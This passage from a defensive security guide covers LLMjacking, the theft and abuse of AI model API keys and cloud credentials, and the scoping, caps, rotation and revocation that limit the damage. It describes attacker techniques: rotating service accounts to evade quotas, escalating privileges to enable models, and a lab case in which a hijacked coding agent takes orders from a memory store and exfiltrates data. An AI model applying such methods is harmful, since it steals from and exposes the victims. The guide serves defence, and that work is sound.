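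Per-account quotas are less effective against a thief whose cloud credential is powerful enough to create more accounts. One attacker in Google's investigation kept creating and deleting service accounts, which are accounts for programs instead of people, to get around the limits on each one. The researchers call this method "burn and rotate". *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the attacker also watched the cloud provider's billing page to see how much the victim was paying.

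### Files and other data kept with the provider

Many model platforms also store data for their customers, such as uploaded files and notes that agents keep between sessions. In a lab test that the security company Darktrace published in November 2026, a standard API key gave access to storage features as well as the model, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant*.

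For the support company, this could matter more than the bill. Suppose it has uploaded past tickets and its refund policy to the provider for the model to consult. If the stolen key covers those files, the thief could download the tickets and read customers' names, addresses and complaints. If the key also permits changes, the thief could rewrite the policy to approve every refund. The agent would treat the altered policy as the company's own instructions, even after the company revoked the key, until someone compared the file with the original. Neither attack would add much to the bill, so spending alerts wouldn't catch it.

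A breach at Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, shows how far an intruder can get from stored agent data. Fireworks AI, which runs models for Cursor, exposed a key that Cursor had given it. The key opened a storage area and was not a model API key. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, the attacker copied records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025. Some records contained customers' or colleagues' credentials, which opened Cursor's internal business tools and exposed further data. On 29 October 2026 the attacker used a stolen internal credential to place a tampered copy of Anthropic's coding extension in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users.

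The storage was read-only, but the attacker still got further because the records held working credentials. The Drift theft spread the same way, so the support company would have to look for secrets in both its own ticket database and anything its agent stores with the provider.

### Attacking others in the victim's name

A provider attributes every request to the account whose key came with it. If a thief uses the support company's key to attack someone else, the provider's records show the requests as the support company's.

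Bitsight, a security company that monitors underground forums, found an autonomous hacking tool for sale, called MONST3R-AI, that runs on stolen model API keys. The buyer supplies OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys, sets a budget and lists targets, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans*. The seller claims 1,072 findings on 199 scanned machines. Bitsight couldn't verify that figure, but argues that the tool would be effective even if only a small share of the findings were accurate. The budget setting could help a careful buyer stay below the victim's spending alerts.

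The unknown user whose hacking tool ran on a stranger's Ollama server in June also got free computing, but could use only the model on that server. A stolen API key can give a thief access to the provider's strongest models. If the provider notices the abuse, it may suspend the account, which would stop the support agent from working until the company explained what had happened. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Sugue that protecting these resources also spares other people "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks".

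Attackers can keep a model provider from monitoring their prompts by running their own model in the victim's cloud, and the victim pays for the machines. SiliconANGLE reports that Google suspects UNC6508, a group allegedly linked to China, of running open-weight models in compromised cloud environments.

### Moving on into the victim's cloud

In May 2026 the attacker behind the two-minute flood obtained a long-term access key for a cloud identity, checked its permissions, and found that the cloud provider blocked it from using models. The attacker then obtained temporary credentials, raised their own permissions and used the cloud's administration console to complete the steps that unlock model access. SiliconANGLE reports that the attacker gained administrator rights and submitted the form on which customers describe their intended use.

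Leaving the models disabled therefore did not protect the victim, because the attacker could use the stolen identity to enable them. CrowdStrike concluded that many of the requests came from the attacker's customers, since they varied in size and called several models in several regions. CrowdStrike did not publish a final bill for the case.

In several Mandiant investigations, the victims' AI services were off at the time of the break-in, and the attackers used stolen keys to turn them on. Jamie Collier, an adviser in Google's threat intelligence group, described the threat at a briefing in Warsaw. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026), which covers the briefing, concludes that a company with a cloud account can become a victim even if it uses no language models.

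A separate intrusion, which Channel Insider's *Google Warns AI Agent Attacks Put MSPs, Cloud Customers at Risk* dates to April 2026, went well beyond using models. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約* gives the sequence:

1. The attacker found a GitHub access token that a developer had exposed by mistake, and used it to enter the organisation's Google Cloud environment.
2. They switched on Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI service for businesses, and set up their own agent software on servers open to the internet.
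3. They created a service account with editing rights and exported its key.
4. They searched the organisation's data warehouse for tables that held API keys and other credentials.
5. They ran an AI system on the organisation's own data, requested a larger GPU quota and started several large machines.

The third step made the intrusion hard to end, because the attacker could still have returned with the exported key if the organisation had revoked only the GitHub token. In Google's November cases, attackers also left themselves extra accounts, including one disguised as an internal tool for reducing cloud bills. Another attacker gained administrator credentials through a flaw in a model gateway.

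Some intruders move faster than most staff could respond. In a case Sysdig investigated, an attacker found AWS credentials in publicly readable storage and raised their privileges in less than ten minutes. They moved through 19 AWS identities, used the victim's access to Amazon's model service, Bedrock, and started GPU machines to train a model. Sysdig suspects the attacker used language models throughout, partly because the attack was so fast.

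An operator who calls models through a cloud account should therefore draw arrows on the attack graph from the agent's credential to everything it can open or change, including its own permissions. For the support company, a cloud credential that could edit permissions would undo much of the separation between its zones.

### Signs of misuse

A single call with a stolen key looks like any other call, because the credential is valid and the request is normal. CrowdStrike's investigators look for combinations of speed, frequency and context, and the cases above suggest what those combinations might be.

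| Sign | Likely reason | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny requests | The thief is checking that the key works or that the service is available | Request log with token counts |
| A model or region that the company doesn't use | Resellers serve customers who want different models | Request log, and often the provider's usage page |
| A new service account or key, especially one that soon disappears | The thief is getting round limits or keeping a way back in | Administrative log |
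| An AI service switched on, or a request for more quota | The stolen identity had no access to models, or not enough | Administrative log |
| Calls from unknown addresses | The thief uses the key from other machines | Request log, if it records the caller's address |
| Use outside working patterns | The thief or their customers keep different hours | Request log or hourly usage figures |

The earliest sign is a small test request, which is easy to miss. A group that collected keys from public code on GitHub tested them with requests that limited the reply to one token, according to Clubic's *Abonnements IA à prix cassés pour les clients*. Such a request confirms that a key works but is too small to trigger an alert for abnormal use. The attacker in CrowdStrike's case also sent small requests during the attack to check that the service was still running.

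These requests stand out because an agent's own traffic is regular. Every prompt from the support agent begins with its 6,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, so a request with 20 input tokens can't come from the agent, and the company can raise an alarm at the first one. The agent also calls one model from one known address, so a request to another model or from another address is suspicious too. Activity at 3 a.m. is a weaker sign, because customers write tickets at night, but it would be a stronger one for a coding assistant that staff use only in office hours.

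METR's usage was not this regular. It routinely ran large evaluations, and its staff were used to odd rate-limit errors, many of which didn't reflect high use. An organisation whose legitimate use varies this much could give each project its own key, so that usage from other projects doesn't hide a spike in one.

### Which logs to keep

The signs in the table appear in two kinds of log. The administrative log records who created an account, changed a permission or switched on a service. The request log records each model call, and a detailed version also includes the prompt and the reply.

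Cloud providers differ in how much they log. According to Red Canary, a security company, AWS's CloudTrail service records the API events that reveal LLMjacking. For Azure, the company recommends putting Microsoft's API Management gateway in front of the model service, because operators otherwise have very limited visibility. Google Cloud's audit logs cover administrative activity on Vertex AI, its model service, but operators must enable full data-level logging themselves.

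Attackers know about these differences. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a typical thief who checks whether Bedrock's log of model calls is on before using the models, and Sysdig's first case in 2024 included similar checks. An operator who leaves this log off makes the account more attractive to thieves. Checking the setting is itself an API call that a support agent has no reason to make, and it can appear in the administrative log. However, a log of full prompts would hold every customer record that the agent had processed, so it would need at least as much protection as the ticket database.

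A company that buys directly from a model developer may have only a usage page, which typically breaks down consumption by key and model but may not show where calls came from. The company can make up for this by having the runtime log the time, model and token count of every call it sends, and keeping that log where the runtime can't alter it.

### Late alerts and low volumes

Providers measure usage first and turn it into charges later, often in batches, so a billing alert responds to use that has already happened. If charges appeared on the account six hours after use, a victim at the average rate of the Jet Night case would owe about $700,000 before seeing the first charge. The alert also only sends a message, so the charges continue until someone reads it and acts. A spending limit that stops requests doesn't depend on someone reading a message, but it needs current usage figures to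 work in time.

Some victims learn of the theft only from the monthly invoice. PYMNTS's *The CFO’s Guide to LLMjacking* observes that companies didn't design their payment controls for fraudulent costs that build up at machine speed. Accounts departments normally check that a bill comes from a real supplier and is for a service the company uses, and a bill inflated by LLMjacking passes both checks. Companies should send usage data to their security staff as well as their accountants.

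METR's credits were free, so it had no bill that would have shown the unusual usage and no natural ceiling on spending. At the time, it also could not set a spending limit on that type of key. Its internal dashboard didn't show rate-limited requests to all users. METR has since added spending alerts to keys where possible and started monitoring for unusual key use.

Alerts on the number of requests can arrive sooner, but a thief can stay below the threshold. Sysdig monitored attackers' use of Bedrock for several months in 2024 and counted only hundreds of requests a day before two large spikes in July. Thieves can also get around per-address limits by spreading their requests across machines. NHI Management Group describes a 2025 campaign called TruffleNet that used more than 800 machines to test stolen AWS keys. Mixers hold many keys, so they can spread use across victims too. If a mixer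 divided Jet Night's 500,000 calls evenly among 500 stolen keys, each victim would see only 1,000 calls.

The support company's agent handles 300 tickets a day with about five calls each, or 1,500 calls in total. If the company set an alert at twice that number, a thief could add 1,000 calls every day without triggering it. A lower threshold would cause false alarms whenever customers filed more tickets than usual.

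Comparing the provider's call count with the runtime's own log works better than a threshold. If the provider reports 2,500 calls in a day and the log contains 1,500, someone else made the other 1,000. The comparison would reveal even a thief who made ten calls a day, provided that both counts treat retries and failed requests the same way. It works only if no other application uses the key, because the provider's count would include that application's calls. It also fails if the intruder controls the runtime and sends requests through it, because those calls appear in both counts.

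## Limiting what a model credential can do

Alerts about a stolen key can arrive hours late, so the damage depends mainly on what the key could do when it was stolen. An operator can restrict a credential to a particular holder, project, network, and set of functions and models, and can limit its request rate, spending and lifetime.

### Who holds the credential

Teams often start with one key that all their programs share. If someone steals it, the provider's records show a single caller, and the team can't revoke the key without stopping every program. If each agent has its own credential, the team can see which one leaked and revoke only that one. The thief's requests are also easier to notice because they aren't mixed with other programs' traffic.

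Even a key that belongs to one agent doesn't prove who is using it. In *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) criticise static API keys because any person or service that obtains one can call the API. They also object that the keys give broad, unscoped access and that people leave them in configuration files and logs. Teams use them because a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get an agent working. Fisher and Galluzzo recommend tokens that are issued as needed, have narrow permissions and work for only one service.

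Their point about identity applies to every static key, but their point about scope is too sweeping for today's model providers, which let customers confine a key to one project with its own limits. Short-lived tokens share part of static keys' weakness, since most also work for whoever presents them. Fisher and Galluzzo note that some protocols tie a token to a private key that its holder never sends. OpenAI's tokens have no such tie, according to its *Workload identity token exchange*. However, if a program identifies itself with a certificate, OpenAI also requires an accepted certificate with each API request, so a thief needs more than the token.

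Anthropic's *Workspaces* explains that a personal key stops working soon after its owner leaves the workspace, while a service account's key keeps working even if the employee who created it has left. A service account suits an agent better, but someone must revoke its key when the company retires the agent.

### Projects, functions and models

Anthropic divides a customer's account into workspaces, and OpenAI divides it into projects. Each request to Anthropic runs in one workspace and can reach only the uploaded files, queued batches and skills (reusable instructions) stored there. If the support agent has its own workspace, someone who steals that agent's key can't read the billing agent's files. Some Anthropic keys, however, let the caller name a workspace in each request and choose any that the key's owner can access, which removes this protection.

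The support agent only needs to send prompts and receive replies. Anthropic's *WIF reference* describes a scope for this, "workspace:inference", for use with workload identity federation, in which a program exchanges proof of its identity for a short-lived token. A thief with a token limited to this scope can use the models but can't open the stored tickets or rewrite the refund policy. OpenAI lets operators attach permissions to each link between an outside identity and a service account. If they attach none, the token gets all of the service account's permissions.

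Limiting a credential to one model blocks access to the most expensive alternatives and makes the key less useful to resellers. Anthropic's token scopes can't specify a model. The nearest substitute is to set a very low workspace rate limit on every model the agent doesn't use.

### Which Anthropic credentials reach stored data

In a lab test, Darktrace stored orders for a hijacked copy of Claude Code in a memory store on Anthropic's platform. A memory store is a set of text files in which agents keep notes between sessions. The agent then moved a 1 GB file out through the platform's file storage. All of this traffic went to an address that any egress rule for Claude Code has to allow. Tim Bazalgette, Darktrace's chief AI officer, told Help Net Security that a standard API key gives access to memory stores but "OAuth credentials don't". OAuth is a standard for issuing tokens with set permissions.

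Anthropic's federated tokens are also OAuth tokens, but their default scope, "workspace:developer", grants the same access as an API key for the same workspace, according to the company's *Workload Identity Federation*.

According to Anthropic's list of scopes, the default scope for federated tokens covers every non-administrative function in the workspace, including Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents. The sample requests in Anthropic's *Using agent memory* show that memory stores belong to that service, so a token with the default scope can reach them. A token with the inference scope can't, and the platform returns an error if a request uses one to reach them.

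Bazalgette did not specify which OAuth credentials he meant. He was probably describing the tokens from Claude Code's browser login, because his test involved Claude Code on a developer's machine, where the program normally asks the user to log in that way. But when a developer logs in with an account for the Claude Console, Anthropic's site for API customers, Claude Code creates an API key for that person, so a browser login doesn't always result in an OAuth token.

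| Credential | Can send prompts | Can reach memory stores |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace API key | Yes | Yes |
| Federated token, default scope | Yes | Yes |
| Federated token, inference scope | Yes | No |
| OAuth credentials in Darktrace's test | Yes | No, according to Bazalgette |

Bazalgette advises customers to use OAuth or federation wherever a platform allows it. If a company does this but keeps Anthropic's default scope, someone who steals its token can still reach its files and memory stores, so it should also select the inference scope. That scope limits only the company's own token, so an intruder inside the runtime could still upload data with a key from their own Anthropic account, as in the Claude Cowork case, unless a proxy blocks credentials from other accounts.

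### Networks and lifetimes

If a credential works only from the company's own IP addresses, a thief can't use a copy elsewhere and needs continued access to the company's network. OpenAI applies a customer's list of permitted addresses to federated tokens as well as to keys. Anthropic's federation rules check the claims in a program's identity token, such as its name, but not the address it calls from. An address list doesn't stop an intruder already in the runtime, and it can't distinguish between programs that reach the internet through one shared address.

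A static key can remain useful for months. In the METR incident, a thief used one for three weeks. Anthropic's federated tokens last between one minute and 24 hours, with a default of one hour, and OpenAI's last at most an hour. A one-hour token found in a day-old log has already expired.

### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how much someone with a stolen credential can use before the company cuts off access. Anthropic's *Rate limits* sets per-minute limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens, which rise with the customer's tier. In the lowest standard tier, a customer can send Claude Opus 5.5 up to two million input tokens and receive up to 400,000 output tokens per minute.

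Those numbers apply to one model. Anthropic gives each of ten models or model groups its own allowance, so a thief can use all ten at once. The lowest tier's allowances add up to 17 million input tokens a minute. Fast mode and queued batches have separate limits.

Input tokens read from Anthropic's prompt cache don't count towards the rate limit. A customer with a limit of two million input tokens a minute can therefore process ten million a minute if four-fifths of them come from the cache. The customer still pays for cached tokens, at a fraction of the normal price.

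Anthropic also limits how quickly a customer's use of a model can grow. Each minute, use can rise only one step above its recent peak. This initially slows someone with a stolen credential, but the limit rises as their requests succeed, and it doesn't apply to batch requests.

### Hard caps and alerts

A hard cap, unlike an alert, stops requests when spending reaches a set amount. Anthropic enforces hard monthly caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000 for its Start, Build and Scale tiers. Customers with custom terms have no monthly cap unless they set one.

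The top standard spending cap is too high to protect a small company. If the support company spends $1,800 a month, it has outgrown the Build tier and its cap is $200,000. Anthropic also moves customers up a tier as their use grows, so the company shouldn't treat the tier's cap as its budget. It can set lower spending limits for the organisation and for each workspace, and requests fail when spending reaches either limit.

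The default workspace, which every customer has, is a poor place for an agent that needs a spending limit. A limit there might miss some use, including Managed Agents sessions and prompts that staff try out in the Console, though the organisation's own limit covers all of it. Customers who buy Claude through Anthropic's platforms on Amazon's or Google's cloud can't set a spending limit on the default workspace.

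### The most a thief can spend

With a hard cap and a rate limit, a company can calculate its worst case in advance. Let C be the spending cap, r the number of tokens the provider accepts per minute, p the highest price per token, and t the number of minutes until someone cuts off the credential. In t minutes the provider accepts at most r × t tokens, and each costs at most p, so the charges can't exceed r × p × t. The cap stops them at C however fast the thief works. Both limits apply, so the smaller one sets the bound:

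**loss ≤ min(C, r × p × t)**

Suppose the provider accepts two million tokens a minute and the highest price is $25 per million. A thief with the key can then spend $50 a minute. If the theft begins on Friday evening and nobody notices until Monday evening, the charges can reach $216,000. With a $5,000 spending cap, requests stop after 100 minutes. If the company revokes the key before then, the loss depends on the rate limit; otherwise, the cap limits it to $5,000.

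An alert at $5,000 gives much weaker protection. If someone reads it ten hours after the provider sends it, the thief has spent another $30,000.

If a provider sets separate limits for several models, r × p has to include all of them, along with cached tokens. In this example, a ten-minute delay in the usage figures would let the thief spend another $500 past the cap. Monthly caps reset, so a theft that runs past the end of the month can use up two of them, or $10,000. But the company's own spending also counts towards the cap, so the thief can spend less than the full amount.

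The bound covers only what the company pays for model use. Downloading old tickets or rewriting the refund policy costs almost nothing, so the worst case for stored data depends on which records the credential can access, and only a narrower workspace or scope reduces it. The bound also does not cover GPU machines that a thief rents with a cloud credential, or attacks made on other people in the company's name.

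### What the providers offer

The controls of Anthropic and OpenAI differ most in how they treat functions and networks.

| Limit on | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Person, service account or federated program | Service account, which a federated program can act as |
| Project | One workspace per federated token | One project per service account |
| Functions | Inference only, or everything non-administrative | Optional permissions for each federated identity |
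| Models | Low per-model rate limits in a workspace | Permitted models in the project's settings |
| Network | Not part of a federation rule | Address list, and optional client certificates |
| Speed | Per model, for the organisation and each workspace | Per model, for the organisation and each project |
| Money | Hard monthly caps, plus alerts | Project budgets, which only sent alerts in 2025 |
| Lifetime of federated tokens | 1 minute to 24 hours | Up to 1 hour |

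The three big clouds use their general permission systems, which can define a caller's rights in more detail. The next table shows long-standing features. Cloud providers often add controls, so an operator should check the current settings, especially for spending.

| Limit on | Amazon Bedrock | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | AWS role or user | Microsoft Entra identity, or a key for a whole resource | Service account |
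| Project | AWS account | Azure resource | Google Cloud project |
| Functions | A policy can allow only the calls that run models | A role can run models without deploying new ones | A custom role can allow only model calls |
| Models | A policy can name each model | Only models that the company has deployed | A policy for the organisation can list permitted models |
| Network | Conditions on addresses or private connections | Firewall and private connections for each resource | A perimeter around chosen projects |
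| Speed | Quotas per account, region and model | Token limit for each deployment | Project quotas for some models |
| Money | Alerts, which can trigger a blocking policy | Alerts | Alerts, which can trigger the customer's own shut-off program |
| Lifetime | 15 minutes to 12 hours for temporary role credentials | From about an hour to a day for Entra tokens | 1 hour by default for access tokens |

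On Bedrock, an operator can write a policy that lets one role call one model from one private connection. Anthropic's own platform doesn't support rules that exact, but its spending cap stops requests without extra work by the operator. A shut-off triggered by a billing alert is less protective than a cap because spending continues until the billing data arrives. At $3,000 an hour, an eight-hour delay would cost $24,000.

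On Azure, shared resource keys remove much of this precision because they work for every model deployed in the resource. An operator who wants separate identities should disable the keys and use Entra.

### Keeping administrative rights apart

A spending cap works only if someone who steals the credential can't raise the cap. The identity that calls the model should therefore have no right to create keys or service accounts, switch on models, request more quota, change permissions or edit limits. In a case CrowdStrike reported, the attacker got around a block on models by raising a stolen identity's permissions.

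Anthropic uses a separate type of key for administration. Its *Create an Admin API key* explains that only organisation admins can create one in the Claude Console, and that these keys have no selectable scopes. A script that only reads usage figures therefore holds a key that can also change rate limits and permanently archive workspaces. The job that checks the provider's call count against the company's own log needs such a key, so that job belongs in the administration zone and never in the agent's runtime.

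Anthropic's sample code for administrative tasks reads the admin key from ANTHROPIC_API_KEY, the same environment variable that holds an agent's ordinary key. A developer who copies settings between programs could easily give an agent the admin key. Keys that aren't tied to a single workspace also need care, because Anthropic lists them among the credentials that can manage workspaces and members.

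Federated tokens reduce the risk of such mistakes. OpenAI's federated tokens can't call its administrative functions. At Anthropic, a federation rule's scope limits what its tokens can do, so a token with the developer scope gets no administrative access even if its service account has the admin role. A program needs a token with the "org:admin" scope to change federation rules, according to Anthropic's *Manage WIF with the Admin API*. That token can create rules only for the developer and inference scopes, so a thief couldn't use it to create more admin rules but could still create rules that give access to the company's models and files.

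Staff accounts also need limits, because any workspace developer can create API keys. Anthropic offers a "limited developer" role that can't open memory stores or download files in the Console, but an API key that someone in this role creates can still reach the stored data. The support company should therefore give few people a developer role in its production workspaces.

### The support agent's credentials

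The support company runs two agents, one for support and one for billing, in both production and testing, so it needs four credentials. Each belongs to its own service account and workspace, has the inference scope and lasts an hour. The refund policy goes into the prompt, so neither agent needs the provider's file storage.

| Credential | Requests per minute | Input tokens per minute | Monthly cap |
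|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent, production | 20 | 100,000 | $3,000 |
| Support agent, testing | 5 | 50,000 | $200 |
| Billing agent, production | 10 | 50,000 | $1,000 |
| Billing agent, testing | 5 | 50,000 | $200 |

The numbers are based on normal use. The support agent makes about 1,500 calls a day, each with roughly 6,500 input tokens and 300 output tokens. At assumed prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, without caching discounts, that costs $60 a day or $1,800 a month. At its busiest, the agent makes ten calls a minute, using 65,000 input tokens. The company also sets an organisation-wide cap of $5,000, slightly above the four workspace caps combined.

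If the company limits output to 20,000 tokens a minute and sets very low limits on other models, a thief with the support agent's token can spend about $1 a minute on new input and output. That is $60 an hour, compared with $3,000 in the earlier example. If cached text costs $0.50 per million tokens, resending 100,000 cached tokens 20 times a minute costs another $60 an hour. Longer cached texts cost more, so the company still needs the monthly cap.

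Testing needs its own credential because developers copy test settings to laptops and shared scripts. A thief who finds the testing credential can spend at most $200 a month. The testing workspace holds no customer data if the company tests with invented tickets.

### What narrow credentials cost

The number of credentials grows with the number of agents and environments. Four credentials are easy to manage, but a company with 40 agents in three environments needs 120, and Anthropic allows 100 workspaces by default. OpenAI allows 50 identity providers with 50 service account mappings each, which is enough for most companies. With federation, staff don't have to store a secret for every agent, but they still have to review a rule for each one and delete it when they retire the agent.

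Setting a limit on a workspace doesn't reserve capacity for it. Anthropic checks every request against both the workspace's limit and the organisation's, so all workspaces draw on the same total. A limit on the support agent's workspace stops a thief who steals its token from using up everyone else's capacity, but a thief with another workspace's token can still use up the support agent's. To guarantee the support agent its 100,000 tokens a minute, the company has to limit the other workspaces so that their combined use leaves that much free. Tight limits can also reject normal traffic. Anthropic may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one per second, so an agent that sends several calls together needs a queue to space them out.

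The most serious drawback of a spending cap is the outage when spending reaches it. A thief can still use up the $3,000 and stop the support agent until the next month begins or someone raises the limit. For most companies, a few hours of unanswered tickets cost less than a six-figure bill. A hospital or an emergency service might decide otherwise, and should then choose a higher cap and have staff watch usage at all hours.

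The support company can shorten the outage by setting alerts below the cap, for example at $2,000, and naming someone who may raise the limit. The runtime also needs to recognise the error. Anthropic returns status 400 when spending reaches a limit that the customer set, and status 429 when it reaches the tier's cap. Status 429 also signals an ordinary rate limit, after which a program should wait and try again. At the tier's cap, retries fail until access resumes, so the runtime should read the error code and pass the tickets to staff. Before raising the limit, whoever responds should find out why spending rose and revoke any stolen credential, because otherwise the thief can spend the extra money too.

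## Rotating keys and replacing them with short-lived tokens

A narrow scope and a spending cap limit how much a thief can do with a stolen credential, and the credential's lifetime limits how long they can do it. A company can shorten that time by regularly replacing its static keys, or by having its programs request tokens that expire by themselves instead of using static keys.

### Replacing a key without an outage

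Rotating a key means creating a new one and revoking the old one. Providers let a customer hold several valid keys at once, so the agent never has to run without one. The support company would rotate its agent's key like this:

1. Create a second key for the same service account and workspace, with an expiry date.
2. Put the new key where the agent reads it, such as a secrets manager, and restart every copy of the agent.
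3. Confirm that nothing still uses the first key.
4. Revoke the first key.

A forgotten script that still uses the first key will fail as soon as the company revokes it, so the outage risk depends on the third step. OpenAI records when each project key was last used. Anthropic's customers have been able to break down usage by key and by service account since 29 October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. These figures can lag. Paddle, a payments company, warns its customers that its last-used dates are accurate only to within an hour and tells them to wait at least that long after the switch. The wait also has to cover the longest gap between runs of any program that might hold the key, because a script that runs once a month may not show up in a day's figures.

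Anthropic's *Authentication* describes two ways to revoke a key, disabling it reversibly or deleting it permanently. The company can therefore disable the first key for a while before deleting it, and switch it back on if a forgotten program breaks.

An expiry date limits the damage if nobody rotates the key. Anthropic's console offers 3 hours, 1 day, 7 days, 30 days, a custom period or no expiry, and nobody can change the date afterwards. An expired key can't be reactivated, so a missed rotation causes an outage. Anthropic emails the person who created the key a week before it expires, or a day before if the key's lifetime is between 7 and 14 days. Keys with shorter lifetimes expire without warning. Because the email goes to one person, who may have changed jobs, the company should keep its own list of expiry dates.

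Anthropic, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral also let administrators enforce a maximum lifetime for new keys. According to Mistral's *API key expiration policy*, this limit is off until an administrator enables it.

### Thieves who act within seconds

Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* suggests rotating keys on a regular schedule, for example every 90 days. On a 90-day schedule, a key stolen at a random moment stays valid for another 45 days on average. Two experiments with decoy servers in 2026 show that thieves need only a small part of that time.

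CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) reports on a decoy AI server that offered AWS keys in configuration files for five days in May. The keys were canaries, fake credentials that raise an alarm when someone uses them. In six cases, the thieves first called AWS about 30 to 105 seconds after reading the file. In a seventh, they called 37 minutes later. Often one machine collected the key and another tested it, too quickly for a person to have copied it between them.

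hrbrmstr (2026), in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot*, describes thieves who went straight for AI models. On 29 August, a machine in Tokyo collected 17 sets of decoy AWS credentials. Within ten seconds it was using them to call the cheapest text model on Amazon Bedrock, and it made 19 calls in all. A machine in Brussels did the same on 3 September, again after ten seconds. AWS refused every call, because the author had attached a policy to the decoy identity that denied everything.

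Both experiments used AWS credentials, and thieves may act faster or slower with model providers' keys. But the Tokyo thief's tool also searched for the files where Claude, Cursor and other AI programs keep their keys, so its operator wanted those keys too.

The next table shows what a thief could spend on average at different rotation intervals. It uses the rate of $50 a minute from the earlier example and assumes no spending cap.

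| Credential's lifetime | Average time left when stolen | Possible charges |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 days | $3.24 million |
| 1 day | 12 hours | $36,000 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | $1,500 |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | $250 |

Rotating keys every 90 days barely limits a thief who starts using a stolen key within a minute. Even with nightly rotation, a stolen key keeps working for half a day on average. People can't rotate keys by hand every hour, so hourly lifetimes require a system that issues credentials automatically.

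Short lifetimes don't prevent the first call either. The credentials stolen in Tokyo were temporary, and the thief still used them within ten seconds. The policy stopped the thief, so short lifetimes don't replace narrow permissions.

Alarms based on AWS's activity log also come too late to stop the first calls, since AWS usually delivers log entries 5 to 15 minutes after the event. A canary, or decoy key, gives an earlier warning. If the support company leaves one beside the real key, a thief who tries both in quick succession reveals the theft while it is happening.

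Scheduled rotation still helps against thieves who don't use a key right away. Old keys survive in backups, chat messages, logs and the laptops of former staff, and rotation makes those copies useless. CyberDesserts recorded attempts to use one decoy key at least 17 hours after it had shut the server down. The attempts came from machines that had never visited the server, so someone had passed the key on. Rotation also ends thefts that nobody notices. If METR's key had expired after seven days, the thief could have spent about $200,000 instead of $600,000, provided they couldn't steal the replacement key in the same way.

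GitHub scans public repositories for Claude API keys and notifies Anthropic when it finds one. Anthropic then deactivates the key without waiting for the customer to act, and emails the owner.

### Emergency revocation

A normal rotation keeps the agent running by creating and testing a new key before revoking the old one. After a theft, this order is wrong because it also keeps the thief's copy working. Anthropic advises customers to revoke a suspect key immediately. The agent then stops until the new key is in place, so some tickets at a support desk would have to wait.

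Revoking one key may not be enough, because intruders often create further credentials. The support company should work through these steps in order:

1. Disable the stolen key. If it isn't clear which key leaked, disable every key in the affected workspace.
2. Revoke administrative access that the intruder may have gained, including admin keys and the sessions of any staff account involved. If there is already evidence of such access, this step comes first, because an administrator can undo all the others.
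3. List every API key, service account and federation rule created since the intrusion began, including those that someone has since archived.
4. Remove each one that no member of staff can account for.
5. Close the original leak, such as an exposed file or a compromised server.
6. Create a new key, deploy it, and watch for further use of the old ones.

If the company carried out the last two steps in the opposite order, the intruder could simply collect the new key.

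Staff need an administrator's own login for part of this work. According to Anthropic, the functions that manage service accounts and federation require a token with the "org:admin" scope and don't work with admin API keys. An emergency script that holds only an admin key can list and disable API keys but would miss a federation rule the intruder had added. The lists also omit archived items by default, so staff could overlook an intruder who created and removed accounts to get around limits, as one attacker in Google's investigation did.

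Staff should search for keys by creation time, not by creator, because Anthropic leaves the creator field empty for some keys, including those that a federated program created. Removing a suspicious person's account also doesn't remove every key they made, because Anthropic's older workspace keys don't belong to a person and keep working after their creator leaves.

Anthropic won't archive a service account or an issuer while a live federation rule refers to it, so the company has to remove the rule first. This is also the fastest way to keep the intruder from getting new tokens. The company should assume that tokens already issued will keep working until they expire.

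A stolen key may keep working for a while after it is deleted. Leon's *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, a post for the security company Aikido, reports that some of Google's servers accepted a deleted key for up to 23 minutes. Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes* gives a median of about 16 minutes over ten trials. Google first declined to fix this, then reopened the report as a top-priority bug on 22 May 2026. In 23 minutes, a thief spending $50 a minute could add $1,150 to the bill and keep reading files uploaded to Gemini. Operators can measure the delay at any provider by deleting a test key and sending requests with it until the requests fail.

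Temporary credentials cause a similar problem on AWS. An intruder can use a stolen long-term key to obtain them, as the attacker in CrowdStrike's case did, and they keep working after someone deletes the key. To block them, the company has to attach a policy that denies requests made with them.

A spending cap limits the cost of such delays. OpenAI now lets customers turn on hard enforcement for monthly spending limits, and its *Best practices for API key safety* recommends doing so. Charges may still go slightly over the limit because enforcement isn't instantaneous.

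### How workload identity federation works

A static key has to be stored somewhere the agent can read it, and an intruder may be able to read it too. Workload identity federation removes the stored key. Because the platform that runs the agent has a record of which program it started, it can confirm that program's identity to the model provider. The provider then issues a token that expires automatically.

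Anthropic made its version generally available on 17 June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026). It works with AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft Entra, GitHub Actions, Kubernetes and other platforms that follow OpenID Connect, a standard for signed statements about who someone is. An administrator first sets up three things:

- The issuer is the system that vouches for programs, here the support company's Kubernetes cluster. Anthropic needs its address and its public keys, which let anyone check the cluster's signatures but not forge them.
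- The service account is the identity that the agent will have at Anthropic.
- The federation rule connects the two by stating which of the issuer's programs may act as which service account.

The support agent's rule could look like this:

| Setting | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | system:serviceaccount:application:support-agent | Only programs that run under this Kubernetes account qualify |
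| Audience | https://api.anthropic.com | Identity tokens made for other services don't qualify |
| Target | The support agent's service account | Limits and logs apply to this agent alone |
| Workspace | Support agent, production | The token can't reach other agents' data |
| Scope | workspace:inference | The token can run models but can't open stored files |
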